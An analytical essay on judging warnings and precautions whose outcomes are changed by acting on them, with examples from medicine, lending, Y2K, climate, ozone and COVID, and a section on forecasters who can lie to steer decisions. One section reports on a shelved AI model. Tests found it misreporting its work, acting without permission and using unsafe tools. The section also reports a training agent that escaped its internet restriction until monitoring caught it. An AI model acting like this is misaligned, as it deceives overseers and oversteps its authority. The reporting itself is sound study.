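Keogh and van Geloven tested the weighting method on simulated patients, whose outcomes they could generate under each treatment. When the method's conditions held, it recovered the true performance. The simpler method of scoring only the patients who had followed the relevant treatment course made a correct model look no better than a constant forecast of untreated risk. When the researchers deliberately broke the conditions, the weighted scores were also biased, but less so than the simpler method's scores in 58 of 64 comparisons.

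They also applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for liver transplants between 2014 and 2019. Their models forecast each patient's three-year risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant, first assuming the patient received a liver and then assuming they did not. The average forecast was 11.7% with a transplant and 54.1% without one. After weighting, the model for patients without a transplant ranked them by risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC for patients with a transplant was only 0.55, little better than chance. A single score for the whole waiting list would have hidden this difference, which matters when deciding who should get the next liver.

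### Refused loans and blocked payments

A refusal can remove an outcome altogether, rather than change it as medical treatment does. If a bank rejects a loan application because its model predicts default, it can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. If a card company blocks a suspicious payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome, or label. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the underlying difficulty: the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

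When people act on a system's warnings, they can still see the warnings it missed but not its false alarms. A bank, for example, sees which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* suggests that this imbalance may push decision-makers to be too harsh, since nobody can show them a mistaken refusal.

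Weighting often cannot make up for missing outcomes. If every loan officer rejects applicants with a certain history, there are no loans to such applicants that could be given extra weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for selection often fail on such data, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision. It proposes using the experts' consistency as information about the missing cases. This is reasonable when the experts agree because they are right, but it would also preserve any prejudice they all share.

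A company can recover the missing outcomes by letting some cases through at random. Suppose a card company lets through 1 in 50 of the payments it would otherwise block, chosen at random. In one month it blocks 5,000 payments and lets through 100, of which 40 prove fraudulent. It can then estimate that about 2,000 of the blocked payments were fraudulent and about 3,000 came from honest customers, with a margin of error of about 500 either way. This is inverse probability weighting again, but the company set the probability itself, so it does not have to assume that its records include everything that affected which payments were let through. It could also let through a larger share of small payments than of large ones and adjust the weights to match. The cost is mostly money, so such a holdout is easier to justify than one in a hospital.

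### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Courts cannot easily release defendants at random to evaluate a model. But many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more people before trial than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses these differences in release rates in a method called contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers without estimating what detained defendants would have done.

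Suppose a strict judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of them fail to appear in court. A lenient judge releases 90, and 20 of them fail to appear. The evaluator starts with the lenient judge's 90 and removes the ten defendants with the highest predicted risk. If seven of those ten failed to appear, 13 failures remain among the other 80, so the model does slightly better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The calculation uses only observed outcomes.

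The method works only if cases are assigned to judges at random. If the lenient judge handles less serious cases, the model gets credit for an easier group of defendants. The method also cannot assess a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge does, because no one knows what the ten defendants whom that judge detained would have done if released. Finally, a judge who detains people mainly to prevent violent crime may look worse than a model if the comparison counts only missed court dates.

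A hospital can use differences between doctors in a similar way. Suppose the hospital assigns patients with alerts to doctors at random, and one doctor acts on 90% of the alerts while another acts on 50%. With the untreated risk and treatment effect from the hospital example, 19.5% of the first doctor's patients deteriorate and 37.5% of the second's. The second doctor treats 40 fewer patients in every 100, which raises the deterioration rate by 18 percentage points. If the same trend continues down to no treatment, the rate rises by another 22.5 points to 60%, the true untreated risk.

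This estimate comes from extending a line well beyond the data. It is wrong if the second doctor skips the patients who would have benefited least, because comparing the two doctors would then understate how much treatment helps the remaining patients. It is also wrong if the first doctor gives better care in other ways. Still, the estimate didn't require hiding any alerts, and a hospital with many doctors can check whether their results fall near a straight line.

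### A model that stays accurate because it does harm

In the hospital example, a successful response makes the model look worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse, where a harmful response makes the model look better. A medical centre wants to give fewer cancer patients radiotherapy near the end of life because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the better prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helps most.

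Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone received treatment, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survived for six months. Under the new policy, the first group's survival stays at 60, while the second group's falls to 20. The policy has caused 20 more deaths within six months, but the AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups, which the model predicted would differ in survival, now differ more.

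The case is hypothetical, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. In numerical experiments that did not assume extreme treatment effects, they found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. They also worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting, where a model divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated all patients or none.

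| Patients treated under the new policy | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row of the table and the hospital example in the last, where the fall in AUC from 0.86 to 0.68 is a good sign. These interpretations hold only if the mix of patients stays the same and nothing else affects their outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table to look for harm after a hospital has adopted a model without a proper trial, but they do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

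Calibration gives a clearer sign that something has changed. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, either the treatments did not change or they changed only for patients on whom they have no effect. A model meant to improve treatment should therefore lose its original calibration. If it stays well calibrated in this setting, it has made no difference to patients, though most monitoring programmes would report the good calibration as a success.

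They argue that guidance on monitoring from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency focuses too much on predictive performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had any plan for monitoring after deployment.

### Measuring the benefit

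Even a perfect estimate of a model's accuracy does not show how many events it prevents. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, show that the number of correct alerts in a silent run is only an upper limit on the number of events that acting on the alerts could prevent. In the hospital example, the limit is 60 and the treatment prevents 45. If treatment prevents the same proportion of events in every kind of patient, the model with more correct alerts will prevent more events. If the proportion varies, the model with more correct alerts can prevent fewer. Schuler and colleagues imagine two models with equal sensitivity, each catching 100 events and missing 100. One mostly finds patients who are too ill for treatment to help, so it would prevent fewer events than the other, which finds patients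 who would respond.

A direct test of benefit compares outcomes with and without the alerts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster randomized trial, which randomly gives some caregivers access to the model. Randomizing caregivers instead of patients makes a doctor less likely to apply what they learned from the model with one patient to another who is supposed to be treated without it. If such a trial had the results of the hospital example, 3.3% of patients would deteriorate under caregivers with alerts and 7.8% under the others, so the alerts would prevent 45 events per 1,000 patients. The trial would also measure the model's accuracy if the computer recorded alerts for the second group but hid them from caregivers. In this example, an event would follow 60% of those hidden alerts.

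Where a trial is impossible, evaluators may be able to compare patients whose predicted risk is just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, but only the patients above the threshold get the intervention, so a sudden drop in events just above it is evidence that the intervention works. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts the design to models that developers keep updating, and tests it in simulations based on a model of cardiovascular risk. The design estimates the benefit only for patients near the threshold, who may respond differently from those at the highest risk.

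Ansari and colleagues explain why a hospital's overall event rate is a poor substitute for measuring a model's accuracy, though it is easier to track. The rate may fall after the hospital introduces the model because of the season or a new treatment guideline. If the rate does not fall, the model may still be accurate, and replacing it would not help if clinicians are ignoring the alerts or have no effective treatment to offer.

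A measured benefit does not prove that the model is accurate either. If the hospital gave the same treatment to 100 patients chosen at random, about eight would have deteriorated without it, and the treatment would save about six of them. An alarm that chose patients at random could therefore show a real benefit in a trial against no alarm. The hospital would need the accuracy test to discover that the benefit came entirely from the treatment, and that choosing patients better could have prevented 45 events with the same number of treatments.

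## How can a single averted disaster be judged?

A government that acts on a warning about one disaster has a single case and nobody left unprotected to compare it with, unlike a hospital, which can hide some of its alerts at random. An evaluator must therefore rely on partial evidence, which may include outcomes in places that took fewer precautions and smaller failures of the same kind. The evaluator may also be able to correct the original forecast for what people did, or check it where its assumptions held.

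### Countries that did little about the year 2000

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent as much as US$500 billion on repairs and checks, and January 1, 2000 passed with only minor faults. Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted. He had said so in newspaper articles in 1999, which gave him a position to defend but also committed him to it before the outcome was known.

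His main evidence is the experience of countries that did much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe and the developing world did almost nothing. In September 1999 a US Senate committee was particularly concerned about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. The United States and Australia announced plans to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some countries. No serious failures followed, which counts against officials' public predictions of trouble in such places.

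Two months after the date change, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published its final review, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). It judged that the roughly $100 billion spent in the United States had been necessary, but it called the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that other countries had made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, with the help of American diagnostic software and experience. Multinational companies had also fixed their own foreign sites and pushed their hosts to prepare. Elsewhere, organizations had extra staff standing by, switched to manual operation or set their computers' clocks back.

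These explanations do not all support the conclusion of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. If Italy made more repairs than outsiders noticed, it was a poor example of an unprepared country. Before the event, the committee had complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that acceptable assessments of foreign countries were very difficult to get. If standby staff and reset clocks were enough, then cheap measures worked. That is close to Quiggin's view that most organizations should have fixed faults only after they appeared, with full repairs reserved for a few critical systems.

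Quiggin has two replies to the objection that laggards "piggybacked" on work done elsewhere. First, advocates of the big programmes had said that each country needed to check vast numbers of individual devices, which nobody in America could do for Italy. Second, if piggybacking worked, Australia could have done it too. The second reply is a good argument that Australia overspent, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, because piggybacking requires somebody else to have done the repairs.

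Shared protection also limits how much evidence additional countries can provide. Suppose that each unprepared country had an 80% chance of a serious failure if the danger was real, and no chance otherwise. Three quiet countries would then favour the sceptics by 125 to 1, if their outcomes were independent. But if there was a 30% chance that repairs made elsewhere protected all three, the ratio would fall to about 3.3 to 1, and adding a hundred more quiet countries would hardly change it.

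Some failures also went unrecorded. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Germany and Australia, had listed no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had reported some there. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. People could keep quiet about a wrong invoice or a crashed payroll program but could hardly hide a national power failure, so the comparison between countries is much better evidence about catastrophe than about everyday faults.

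The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, but Quiggin went too far in concluding that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without more repairs. If ten independent critical failures had been due, the chance that all ten would miss 1999 was only about 1%, but if there had been two, it was 42%. Earlier repairs may also have prevented some of the failures due in 1999.

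The other clue came from tests of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results pointed to a rate of 0.001%, or 10 failures in a million chips instead of 20,000 or more. This evidence doesn't depend on comparing countries, and it is the best reason to think that the most frightening forecasts were wrong about the danger itself. The committee defended the spending based on what it knew in 1998 and early 1999, and a precaution can be reasonable for that reason even if the threat turns out to be small.

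The quiet in Italy is therefore good evidence about the value of moving from modest to very thorough preparation, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, claimed in January 2000 that the world as we knew it would have ended if work had stopped two years earlier. No country's experience tests that claim, because none was cut off from everyone else's repairs. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin found in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that there was still no serious evaluation.

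### Correcting a projection for what people did

No country can serve as a comparison when the whole planet is affected. But if a forecast came from an explicit model, an evaluator can separate the model's assumptions about what people would do from its predictions of what would follow. A climate projection combines an assumption about future emissions with a calculation of how the temperature responds to them. If governments cut emissions and the planet warms less than projected, the calculation may still have been right.

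In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. The number rose to 14 after they allowed for differences between the conditions the projections assumed and those that actually occurred.

They divided each model's projected warming by the change in "forcing" it had assumed, without rerunning the old models, and compared this ratio with the observed one. Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. Suppose a model projected 0.30°C of warming per decade and assumed that forcing would rise by 0.6 watts per square metre per decade, a ratio of 0.5°C per watt. If forcing in fact rose by only 0.4 watts, that ratio implies 0.20°C of warming. An observed warming of 0.20°C would then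 support the model's physics, even though the published projection was 50% too high.

The best-known projection in the set, published by James Hansen's team at NASA in 1988, overestimated later warming by about 50% in its middle scenario. This was largely because the scenario assumed too much methane and too many chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and aerosol gases that also destroy ozone. Part of the error arose because an international treaty cut the use of CFCs, which prevented some of the projected warming.

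An evaluator who corrects a forecast's inputs after the outcome is known could make a bad forecast look accurate. That risk is small here because the corrected inputs are physical quantities that other scientists estimated for other purposes. Those estimates are uncertain, however, and a wide margin of error makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent, which may explain some of the rise from 10 to 14. The method also requires a forecaster who wrote down the assumptions, so nobody could apply it to a pundit who said only that the world would get dangerously hot.

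### The world without the ozone treaty

Scientists can use a model that has passed such a check to calculate the outcome that never happened. Atmospheric scientists have done this in "world avoided" studies of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out CFCs. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulated atmosphere in which these gases kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By about 2060, the sunburning ultraviolet radiation at northern mid-latitudes in summer had more than doubled.

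The growth rate matters a great deal over such a period, since a quantity growing at 3% a year increases tenfold from 1987 to 2065. But growth might not have gone unchecked without the treaty. The United States had already banned most CFC aerosols in the 1970s, and other countries or companies might have followed as the damage became visible. The simulation shows the result of doing nothing for eight decades, which would not necessarily have happened without this particular treaty.

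Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) kept closer to what had been observed. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, they used the recorded weather of each year up to 2013 and changed only the amount of ozone-destroying gas. The Arctic winter of 2010–11 was exceptionally cold, which favours ozone destruction, and with uncontrolled emissions it would have produced a deep ozone hole over the Arctic. The Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013. They could check the model by running it with the real amounts of gas and comparing the result with measured ozone, so their counterfactual went only a little beyond the evidence. The projection to 2065 goes much further, because no one has ever measured such an atmosphere.

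### Scoring only the scenarios that came true

Epidemics are harder to model, since human behaviour and the virus can both change within weeks. From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several research teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead. Each round usually had four scenarios, combining two possibilities for one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two for another, such as how easily a new variant would spread.

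In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) assessed the teams' nearly 1.8 million national and state projections. A projection that assumes low vaccine uptake isn't wrong merely because uptake was high, so they compared each scenario's assumptions with later data and looked separately at the weeks when the assumptions were close to reality. On average, the scenarios stayed close for 22 weeks, until an unforeseen variant arrived. During the weeks when the assumptions were close, the teams' combined projection was more reliable than any single team's, and its uncertainty ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should have.

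This separates two ways for a projection to fail. A team may misjudge how an epidemic develops under given conditions, or the conditions may never occur. The hub's record suggests that its models were fairly accurate under given conditions, but that nobody could specify the conditions for more than about five months. However, the valid weeks were, almost by definition, weeks without a major surprise, so they may have been easier to project. Evaluators also have to use the assumptions alone to judge which scenarios were close enough. If the number of deaths influences that judgement, the models will look better than they are.

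A good score on the scenario that happened doesn't show how much the precautions achieved. Suppose one model projects 1,000 deaths with high vaccine uptake and 1,500 with low uptake, while a second projects 1,000 either way. Uptake is high and 1,000 people die. Both projections were correct, but the first model implies that high uptake saved 500 people and the second that it saved nobody. State projections can partly help, because if uptake was high in some states and low in others, each scenario may have come true somewhere. But comparing states has the same weakness as comparing Italy with the United States, because states with low uptake differed in other ways, and travellers carried infections between them.

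### An AI release that did not happen

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

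That describes a standard the model missed. A forecast would have to state the probability of a particular harm by some date if OpenAI released the model. For that harm to occur, the model would have to misbehave in ordinary use, the safeguards around it would have to fail, and the act would have to do damage. Internal tests mainly provide evidence about the misbehaviour. Suppose tests show that a model oversteps its authority in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and customers give it 10 million tasks a day, which makes 1,000 such acts daily. That test result is compatible with a disaster every ten days on average, if one in 10,000 of these acts gets past the safeguards and does serious damage, or with one about every 27 years, if one in 10 million does.

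Even the rate of misbehaviour in use is hard to estimate from tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the predecessor's safety tests, warns that error rates on deliberately difficult conversations do not represent average traffic, so such tests overstate how common misbehaviour is. But the card also lists "evaluation awareness" as a limitation, meaning that a model may recognize a test. If it then behaves better, the test will understate misbehaviour. Without knowing the size of each effect, an outsider can't tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

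A more realistic test uses the kind of work that a model will do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a simulation this large can miss rare misbehaviour. If some kind of misbehaviour never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 at 95% confidence. At a million tasks a day, that would be about 56 cases.

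Different tests can also rank the same models differently. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Both this result and OpenAI's can be true, because a model can behave better in everyday coding and worse when it has an opportunity to attack. Whether a model is safer than its predecessor therefore depends on the situation, and this also applies to the finding that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse.

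Incidents with other models supply evidence that no simulation can. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity exercise in the summer. The attack shows that such systems can do unauthorized things to real organizations, but not that a product on sale would. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the attack is weak evidence about a public release. But OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, and replaying a known attack doesn't show how they would handle a new one.

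Another incident was closer to a near miss. On September 20, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. One barrier failed and another held, so people could cite the event as proof that the safeguards work or that they don't. To estimate the danger, an evaluator would need to know how often an agent gets past every barrier, and those cases are the most likely to be missing from the company's records. The agent was also not GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI withheld, so the incident is better evidence about OpenAI's controls than about that model.

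OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

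If GPT-6.2 Astra causes no serious harm, that won't show that withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was unnecessary, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a different model with stronger safeguards. Customers may still learn from its release how much trouble one of the faults causes in practice, since both models sometimes described their work to users inaccurately. On the evidence so far, it is reasonable to believe that GPT-6.1 Astra had the faults OpenAI described, and that they were worse than in the model already on sale. There is no basis for estimating how much harm releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused.

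### Which evidence needs the fewest assumptions?

The table ranks the kinds of evidence by how much an evaluator has to assume to infer what would have happened without the precaution, from least to most.

| Evidence | What people can observe | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Places that prepared less | The outcome with fewer precautions | The places are comparable, and precautions elsewhere did not protect them |
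| Scenarios whose assumptions held | The outcome in the scenario that occurred | The model is equally good at the scenario that did not occur |
| Projections corrected for what people did | The outcome after the precaution | The same, and the correction is accurate |
| "World avoided" simulations | The outcome after the precaution | The same, and people would have behaved as the simulation supposes |
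| Precursors and near misses | Early steps towards the harm | Tests resemble real use, and someone knows how often safeguards fail and how often damage follows |

Precursors are at the bottom because the data don't include the harm itself, with or without the precaution. The assumption in the second row is unnecessary if the scenario without precautions happened somewhere, but such a case belongs in the first row.

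The ozone simulations need more assumptions than the comparison with Italy, but they are more convincing because scientists can test most of those assumptions separately. Chemists have measured the reactions in laboratories, and instruments recorded ozone falling as chlorine rose. Nobody can now measure how far American repairs protected Italian computers in 1999. OpenAI is in a better position with the simulated coding tasks it presents as a way of forecasting misbehaviour. It monitors the released GPT-6 Astra whenever the model uses tools, so it can compare the forecast rate with the real one and learn how far to trust the same method for a model it decides to withhold.

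## Can forecasts that depend on a decision be scored fairly?

The methods for grading warnings described so far assume that the forecaster reports what it believes. A proper scoring rule gives it a reason to do so only if the forecast does not affect the event. A forecaster whose advice determines what happens next can sometimes score better by lying.

### One forecast for each action

A conditional forecast, which gives one probability for each action, can be correct even when no single forecast is, as in the town with the flood gates. Boeken and colleagues treat their Covid-19 example in the same way. The forecaster gives a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Policy makers choose distancing because its figure is lower, and infections stay low. Both figures remain correct after the decision, because neither depends on what the policy makers choose.

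This works only if the forecast affects the outcome through the action and in no other way. If people read the figure of 100% and stay at home without any official policy, infections fall and the figure for "no distancing" is wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary when we know which variables influence which others but not how strongly. Without it, some pattern of reactions makes every possible forecast wrong.

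The list of actions also has to be detailed enough that a forecast can't change the outcome through a choice the list leaves out. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a professor who asks for a separate forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy a certain restaurant may lead the professor to order something cheap there, which makes the lunch worse.

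A conditional forecast can be right about the action people take and wrong about the others. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast "observationally correct" if it is right for every action that has some chance of being taken, and "counterfactually correct" if it is right for the rest. If the town always closes its gates, its records can confirm the forecast risk of 0.08 with the gates closed but can't be used to test the forecast risk of 0.8 with them open.

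### A lie that nobody tests

Suppose a ministry has to choose between two programmes, and a forecaster knows that programme A would succeed with probability 0.6 and programme B with probability 0.1. The ministry adopts the programme with the higher forecast and gives the forecaster a Brier score for that programme only. If the forecaster is honest, the ministry adopts A, and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

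If the forecaster instead gives A a 5% chance and B its true 10%, the ministry adopts B. The expected penalty is now 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The lie has lowered the chance of success by 50 percentage points, and nobody tests the forecast for A because the ministry never tries A. If the ministry makes many such choices, the forecaster will even look well calibrated in its records, since about one in ten of the adopted programmes succeeds, as forecast.

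The logarithmic score has the same fault, with an expected penalty of 0.67 for honesty and 0.33 for the lie. The expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q the true probability. Honesty minimizes only the first term, but here the forecaster can also reduce the second by steering the ministry towards a programme whose result is easier to predict. Lying would not lower the expected Brier penalty if A had a 95% chance of success, because the penalty for honesty would then be only 0.0475. The incentive to lie is greatest when the better option's result is uncertain and the worse option is almost sure to fail.

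Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that choosing a different score of the same kind can't solve the problem. As Hudson explains, their result assumes a single forecaster, a decision-maker who always takes the action with the most attractive forecast, and a symmetric score, which treats all outcomes alike instead of rewarding success more than failure. Under these assumptions, no score can guarantee that the forecaster will want to reveal the best action and its true probability of success.

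Boeken and colleagues allow the decision-maker to respond to forecasts in other ways, and find that the forecaster may then gain by lying even about the action taken. Suppose the ministry adopts B whenever the forecast for B is at least 15%, and otherwise adopts A. If the forecaster honestly reports 10% for B, the ministry adopts A and the forecaster again expects a penalty of 0.24. If the forecaster reports 15% instead, the ministry adopts B and the expected penalty falls to 0.0925.

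Their impossibility theorem assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, so the problem remains even when a correct conditional forecast exists. The theorem covers decision-makers who respond to a given forecast in a fixed way and those who give every action some chance of being chosen. It applies to any ordinary score, such as the Brier score, under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easily predicted event can beat a perfect forecast of one that is hard to predict. A remedy has to restrict how the decision-maker chooses or base the score on something more than a single forecast and a single outcome.

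### Choosing at random

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proposes that the decision-maker give every action some chance of being taken. The score is then divided by the probability that the decision-maker gave to the action taken. Hospitals can use the same inverse weighting to correct for untreated patients. The table shows the expected penalties if the ministry has a 90% chance of adopting the programme with the higher forecast and a 10% chance of adopting the other.

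| How the ministry chooses and scores | Honest forecasts | Forecaster gives A a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher forecast, ordinary Brier score | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| The higher forecast 90% of the time, ordinary Brier score | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| The higher forecast 90% of the time, Brier score divided by the action's probability | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Random choice alone is not enough, because lying still lowers the expected penalty in the second row. With the weights, the ministry adopts A only one time in ten after the lie, but the penalty on those occasions is multiplied by ten. The weights cancel out the probabilities, so the expected total is the sum of the penalties for the two forecasts, as if the ministry had tried both programmes. The forecaster therefore no longer gains by steering the ministry towards B.

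The drawback is that the ministry sometimes adopts a programme it believes is worse. If it does so one time in ten, its average success rate falls from 60% to 55%. It could reduce the chance to one in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the penalty by a thousand whenever it chose the worse programme. An honest forecaster who gave B a 10% chance would receive a penalty of 810 if the ministry chose B and it succeeded. The method therefore works only with forecasters who care solely about their average score and can withstand an occasional enormous penalty.

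Chen and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for any score that makes honesty about every action strictly the best policy, because such a score exists only if every action has some chance of being chosen. In a market, where the organizer pays the forecasters, the organizer's worst possible loss also grows without limit as the smallest of these chances approaches zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes insurance that transfers this risk to a third party but does not remove it.

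Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action if a lottery selects it, and may not know the exact probability that they will choose each action. Training an AI system on such scores also requires a great deal of data when some actions are rare. A ministry could reasonably use a lottery to choose between two job-training schemes, but a town would not leave its flood gates open at random to encourage honest forecasts.

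### Paying by results

A decision-maker who doesn't want to gamble can give the forecaster a share in the result. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) analyses an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. If the ministry pays the expert a fixed sum whenever the adopted programme succeeds, the expert will want the ministry to adopt A. But this payment gives the expert no reason to say that A's chance of success is 60% instead of 90%.

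They therefore have the decision-maker sell shares at a range of prices. Suppose one share pays 1 if the programme succeeds, and the ministry divides it into many small slices, with prices spread evenly from 0 to 1 per share. An expert who recommends A and believes it has a 60% chance of success will buy every slice priced below 0.6, which reveals that belief. The expert pays 0.18 for these slices and expects to receive 0.36, for an expected profit of 0.18. If the expert recommended B instead, they would buy only the slices priced below 0.1 and expect a profit of 0.005.

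This payment is closely related to the Brier score. If the expert buys up to a price of r and the outcome is y, the profit is

ry − r²/2 = ½[y − (r − y)²],

which is half of the outcome minus the Brier penalty. A's greater chance of success outweighs its larger Brier penalty. The result does not contradict Othman and Sandholm's theorem, because this score is not symmetric.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that, apart from the recommendation itself, such payments can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended action. If the only possible outcomes are success and failure, that value determines the probability of success. But a programme that saves 500 lives for certain has the same expected value as one with an even chance of saving 1,000 or none, so the payment gives the expert no reason to tell the ministry which it is getting. An additional reward for describing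 the risk accurately would encourage the expert to recommend programmes with predictable results. In one of the paper's examples, the best action leads to any of several equally likely outcomes, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. If there are ten equally likely outcomes, an expert paid by a version of the Brier score in which higher is better expects 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the other.

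Boeken and colleagues find a partial way around this limit. If the ministry knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by at least a certain amount, it can add an accuracy bonus that is never larger than that amount, so the bonus can't make a worse action more profitable to recommend. This helps the ministry choose between a bold programme and doing nothing, but not between two programmes that may be almost equally good.

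Hudson's main objection is that the decision-maker has to put a value on every possible outcome, which is difficult when outcomes involve many things that people care about. Payment by results can also fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's values or ability to report honestly. An expert may also have a private interest in the decision. For example, a consultant might get the contract to run B if it is chosen. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scores designed for this case, which most of the other work does not address. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that a decision-maker who consults several experts should not let any of them bet on failure, because that expert would profit from giving bad advice.

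### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson keeps the score symmetric and the decision deterministic but uses at least two forecasters. With two forecasters, each one's score is the other's penalty minus its own, so the scores always add up to zero. If both are equally accurate about the adopted programme, both score zero whichever programme the ministry adopts, and neither gains from steering it towards one that is easier to predict.

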